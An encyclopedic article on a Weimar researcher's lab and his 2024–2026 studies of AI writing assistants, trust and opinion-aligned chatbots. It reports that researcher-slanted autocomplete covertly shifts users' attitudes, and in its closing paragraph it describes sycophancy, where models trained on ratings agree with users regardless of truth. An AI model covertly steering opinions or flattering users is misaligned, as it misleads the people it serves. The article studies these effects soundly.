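Bauhaus-Universität Weimar announced Jakesch's appointment to its Faculty of Media on 15 May 2024. His post is a "W1 professorship with tenure track". W1 is the pay grade of Germany's junior professors, who usually hold fixed-term posts of up to six years. On the tenure track, a junior professor who passes an evaluation moves to a permanent professorship. Thuringia's ministry for economic affairs and science funds the post through PROF-IT 25, a programme to support digitalisation in higher education that pays for three such professorships at the university.

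In an interview published with the announcement, Jakesch described two themes. One was technology assessment, which examines how a technology affects society as people take it up. He wanted to know what happens, and what can go wrong, when AI systems change how people communicate and act. This continues his work at Cornell, and he cited the co-writing experiment as an example. He said that people who write with an AI assistant tend to adopt its "opinions" and ideas "to a great extent". That wording is rather strong, because participants in the experiment wrote most of their sentences without the assistant.

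Jakesch also wanted to study a new theme, how AI could support collective action, meaning cooperation by many people towards a shared goal. He argued that people across the world will have to cooperate better to preserve their livelihoods. He did not describe a particular system or experiment. The theme balances his earlier research, which had mostly looked for harm, although *Trend Alert* had already shown that technology can also help people cooperate on manipulation.

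Jakesch said that he wanted his research to connect with public debates and contribute to society in Weimar and Europe. His earlier experiments had relied heavily on American participants.

### The lab, teaching and consulting

Jakesch's group is called the Computational Social Science Lab, after a field that uses computing to study social questions. It began recruiting at once, offering a three-year doctoral post at 30 hours a week in Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Doctoral Researcher (f/m/d)* (2024). The lab planned to increase the post to full time, and applications were due by 31 May. The university's list of members now includes two doctoral students, Nelson Navajas and Mirjam Nowotny; a "PhD Associate", Isabella Lee Arturo; and two master's researchers, Maximilian Eder and Julian Klüber. According to the lab's university page, more than 20,000 people have taken part in its studies.

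In his first semester, Jakesch taught a project in which students designed their own experiments on the risks of generative AI. The Bauhaus CSS Lab also lists a project on responsible AI and a course on collecting and analysing data about human behaviour, including surveys and the traces people leave online. The responsible AI project covers algorithmic bias and how to explain an AI system's decisions, so it follows on from his research with Microsoft on the values people want such systems to respect.

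Jakesch says he also consults outside the university on "the societal impact of digital technologies". He names no clients or projects, so it is unclear how much of this work he does.

### ClaimGuard

The Bauhaus CSS Lab's main applied project is ClaimGuard, an app that helps people check facts in conversation with an AI system. Germany's Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) funds it. The lab says the app is also meant to improve users' media literacy and build a shared collection of fact-checks, but gives no dates, budget or results.

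Of the lab's listed projects, ClaimGuard comes closest to Jakesch's second theme, because people would work together on something each of them could use. The lab says the project builds on a 2024 study suggesting that conversations with AI can help people identify false claims and overcome their biases.

This work was a change of direction for Jakesch, who had warned about AI systems that change people's minds. A system that can talk people out of false beliefs could presumably also talk them into false beliefs if it were badly designed or slanted. One difference is that people who consult a fact-checking app know they are asking for a judgment, while those in the co-writing experiment thought they were getting help with a paragraph. But knowing this doesn't protect them if the app is wrong. A shared collection of fact-checks could help, provided that users can see the evidence behind each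 one and correct mistakes.

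## Research from Weimar, 2024 to 2026

Collaborators in the United States and France, and a master's researcher in his lab, led most of Jakesch's work from 2024 to 2026. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's publication list includes no study from those years with him as first author. Much of the work addresses two questions from his doctorate: whether AI writing assistants change what their users believe, and whether using AI to write a message reduces trust in the sender.

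### Biased suggestions and attitudes

The largest of these studies, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* on 11 March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, led it, and Jakesch is second author. The study extends the co-writing project he began as a doctoral student, and four of its six authors (Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman) also worked on the 2023 paper. The team preregistered both experiments.

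Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote without help. A second group had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words that participants could accept with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

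Participants rated their views from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people exposed to the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without it. A rough estimate of the effect size is 0.4, about twice the 2023 effect on opinions, assuming individual answers had a standard deviation of a little over one point, as is common on five-point scales.

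The assistant also shifted attitudes more than the fixed list did. This addresses the biggest weakness of the 2023 experiment, whose control group saw no arguments. However, people with the list saw the arguments only once, before they started, while the assistant kept suggesting new text to fit what its users were writing. Repetition and timing could explain some of the difference. The team also made the comparison on only one topic.

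About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too. Self-selection would normally make this result hard to interpret, but in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, opponents of testing were overrepresented in this group, which should have made a shift harder to detect.

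For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, instead of relying on participants to remember their earlier views, as they had in 2023. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not. The 2023 experiment covered only social media, so finding a shift on these more contentious topics makes the result considerably more general.

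Most participants again did not notice the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The result also raises a problem for research ethics, because experimenters usually rely on a debriefing to undo any influence on participants, and this one failed to do so, at least in the short term.

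The new experiments measured only short-term effects, leaving open how the change happens and how long it lasts. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The assistant's slant was also deliberate, as in 2023. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote.

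### Reactive writing

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines the writing process to explain how people who reject every suggestion could still move towards the assistant's view. Bhat, now at the University of Washington, is first author and Jakesch is last. The team used the experimental platform and data from the 2023 study, and presented the paper at CHI in April 2026.

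The researchers first had 19 people in the US and UK write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions either praised or criticised it. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed each person's session, pausing at the suggestions to ask what they had been thinking. The researchers then analysed 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions from 2023, using language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' own text into 20 topics.

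According to classical theories, writers search their memory for something to say, put it into words and then evaluate the result. The interviews suggest that writers using an assistant evaluate first. Its suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often just when the writer was working out the next point, and the writer stopped to read them. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed, and often kept a suggestion because it was well phrased and they saw nothing wrong with it. They drew on their own experience only afterwards, to find examples and wording that made the point their own. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing".

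Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not control which ideas the assistant suggested. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

The 2023 logs broadly fit this account. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because reading suggestions used up much of the time they saved on typing. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people produced with it. People wrote about half of their text on this topic themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with almost four times the odds of covering it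 and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in one's own words.

These odds ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. The software based its suggestions on what a participant had already written, so someone who began by writing about loneliness was likely to get more suggestions about it. The differences between groups are better evidence because the team assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

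*Reactive Writers* explains how an assistant's ideas get into an essay better than it explains how they change the writer's mind. The analysis of the logs did not link the topics people covered to the opinions they gave afterwards, and nobody in the interview study wrote without AI. Bhat and colleagues propose that writers persuade themselves, because people tend to find arguments more convincing after elaborating on them. This would explain why people who accepted no text still changed their views. It might also explain why warnings failed, since people who feel in control have little reason to think a warning applies to them. But self-persuasion remains a hypothesis, and the researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal".

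They recommend that designers show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put ideas that could change the argument in a sidebar. Naaman's simpler rule for himself is to write down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent studies support the broader claim that slanted models can change opinions, though several tested chatbots or finished messages rather than autocomplete. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, cites experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and their decisions about allocating resources. It also reports mixed earlier findings on whether an assistant's bias passes into co-written text, and gives as one likely reason that an assistant in earlier work had no measurable bias to pass on.

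The size of the problem therefore depends on how slanted ordinary products are. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differ significantly in how they frame answers to everyday political questions and can influence users' attitudes. A model may lean differently on a particular topic than it does on average, so calling the whole model "liberal" or "conservative" can mislead.

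*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a drift towards neutrality instead. Participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than in the control group. By contrast, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT made writers seem more extreme. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped.

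One possible reason for the difference is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position to work from. They measured how readers saw the writers and did not test whether the writers changed their minds. But if people come to believe what they have approved, as the co-writing experiments suggest, ordinary assistants may strengthen people's existing views more than they move everyone toward the same view.

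The evidence on warnings is mixed as well. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar lack of effect for messages about four policies, although a label that names AI as the author doesn't warn readers that a message is biased.

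Warnings reduced an AI's influence in two other studies. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about an economic misconception they held. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by 0.86 among those who had first seen a strong message about the chatbot's political bias, a little over a quarter less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning also made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias when classifying tissue samples. In both studies, people could see that the AI was giving them an argument or an answer to judge. That is less obvious with autocomplete, which may be why warnings did less in the *Science Advances* experiment.

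### Expectations of other people's AI use

Jakesch also helped study what people expect of one another when they use AI to communicate. *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of 477 UK adults in August 2021 and 765 US adults in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Zoe Purcell, of Université Paris Cité, led the study. According to the contribution statement in its preprint, *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Jakesch and Nils Köbis had the original idea and carried out the UK survey. Jakesch also created the examples for both surveys, such as an email assistant that rewrites a message and a video call that alters the speaker's expression.

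In both countries, people expected others to use such tools much more than they would themselves. US participants rated the likelihood at 71 out of 100 for others and 40 for themselves. UK participants, who rated open and secret use one after the other, found secret use less acceptable (2.7 against 3.4 out of 5). In the US survey, each person saw only one kind of use, and the difference was only about three points out of 100 and not statistically significant. People may object to secrecy in principle but not think about it unless prompted.

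People's views of what was acceptable predicted how they expected to use AI themselves much better than how they expected others to use it. The preprint concluded that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. That conclusion goes too far, because people may just be less sure how strangers behave, and the US participants rated others' use as slightly more acceptable than their own. The published abstract says only that people don't expect others' use to match what they consider acceptable. The findings may also be dated, since people more familiar with these tools found them more acceptable (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*).

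### Trust when money is at stake

The same five researchers then tested whether AI assistance affects trust when people can lose money by trusting the wrong person. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,637 US participants. Purcell again led the work and collected the data. Jakesch developed the software and helped conceive the study and analyze the data.

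Participants played a trust game, in which one player decides how many of ten points, each worth ten cents, to send to another. The researchers triple the points sent, and the receiver chooses how many to give back. Before the sender decides, the receiver writes a message to win the sender's trust. Half the receivers had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested text as they typed.

In the first experiment, each sender read one message. Trust did not differ significantly between senders who were told the writer had AI help, told the writer had none, or told nothing. In the second, each sender read eight messages, half of them from writers with AI help. Messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but senders said they trusted both kinds of writer equally. It made no difference whether the researchers disclosed the use of AI.

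The benefit in the paper's title is speed. Writers with AI earned about the same trust in less time, so they earned more trust per minute. This advantage was clear in the second experiment with or without disclosure, but in the first it was significant only without disclosure. An exploratory analysis also found that messages with a larger share of AI text earned fewer points, though most writers had used either very little AI text or almost only AI text.

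These results are mostly consistent with the 2019 profile experiments. The distrust in 2019 appeared only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing, so it gives no reason to expect a loss of trust among people who read a single message. Purcell and colleagues also used real AI suggestions, unlike the 2019 study. The suggestions made messages warmer in tone, which may have offset any distrust.

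The second trust experiment is harder to reconcile with the 2019 result. Its senders did see a mix of writers with and without AI help, and half of the senders knew which were which, but disclosure still did not hurt the writers. Attitudes to AI may have changed since 2019. People may also object less to AI help with a message than to a profile written entirely by AI, especially when the message asks a stranger for a few points. The 2019 effect was small, so it could easily disappear in a different setting.

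The University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* describes a study by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar in which people judged senders harshly when they knew AI had written a message. Without that information, they assumed a person had written it and thought well of the sender. Suspicion may therefore be rarer in everyday life than in an experiment that asks about AI. Purcell and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to close relationships, where trust depends more on emotion.

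### AI that agrees with its user

In the co-writing experiments, the researchers decided which side an assistant took, but commercial assistants increasingly adapt to their users. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tests how people respond to an AI that resembles them. Eder, the first author, is from Jakesch's lab. The team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

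The team recruited 1,000 people representative of the UK population and measured how extroverted they were and what they thought about one of five topics, including space exploration and higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the team had told to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against it. Afterwards, participants rated the AI and answered the opinion questions again.

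Sharing an opinion with the AI mattered much more than sharing a personality. Participants found an AI that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.15 and 0.3. Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted AI about equally, but introverts liked the introverted one less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going.

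Participants called one AI persuasive, but a different one changed their minds. On average, opinions moved about 0.2 points towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, and more when the AI disagreed with the participant. Some of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which looks like persuasion if the AI argued for the other side. A group that answered the questions twice without talking to an AI would have shown how much of the movement this explains.

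People's preference for agreement is still a problem for developers because AI companies often train models on users' ratings. This can teach a model to agree with people whether or not they are right, a tendency known as sycophancy. A single conversation can't show whether such a model makes people more certain over months of use, and Eder and colleagues call for studies of repeated, everyday use.
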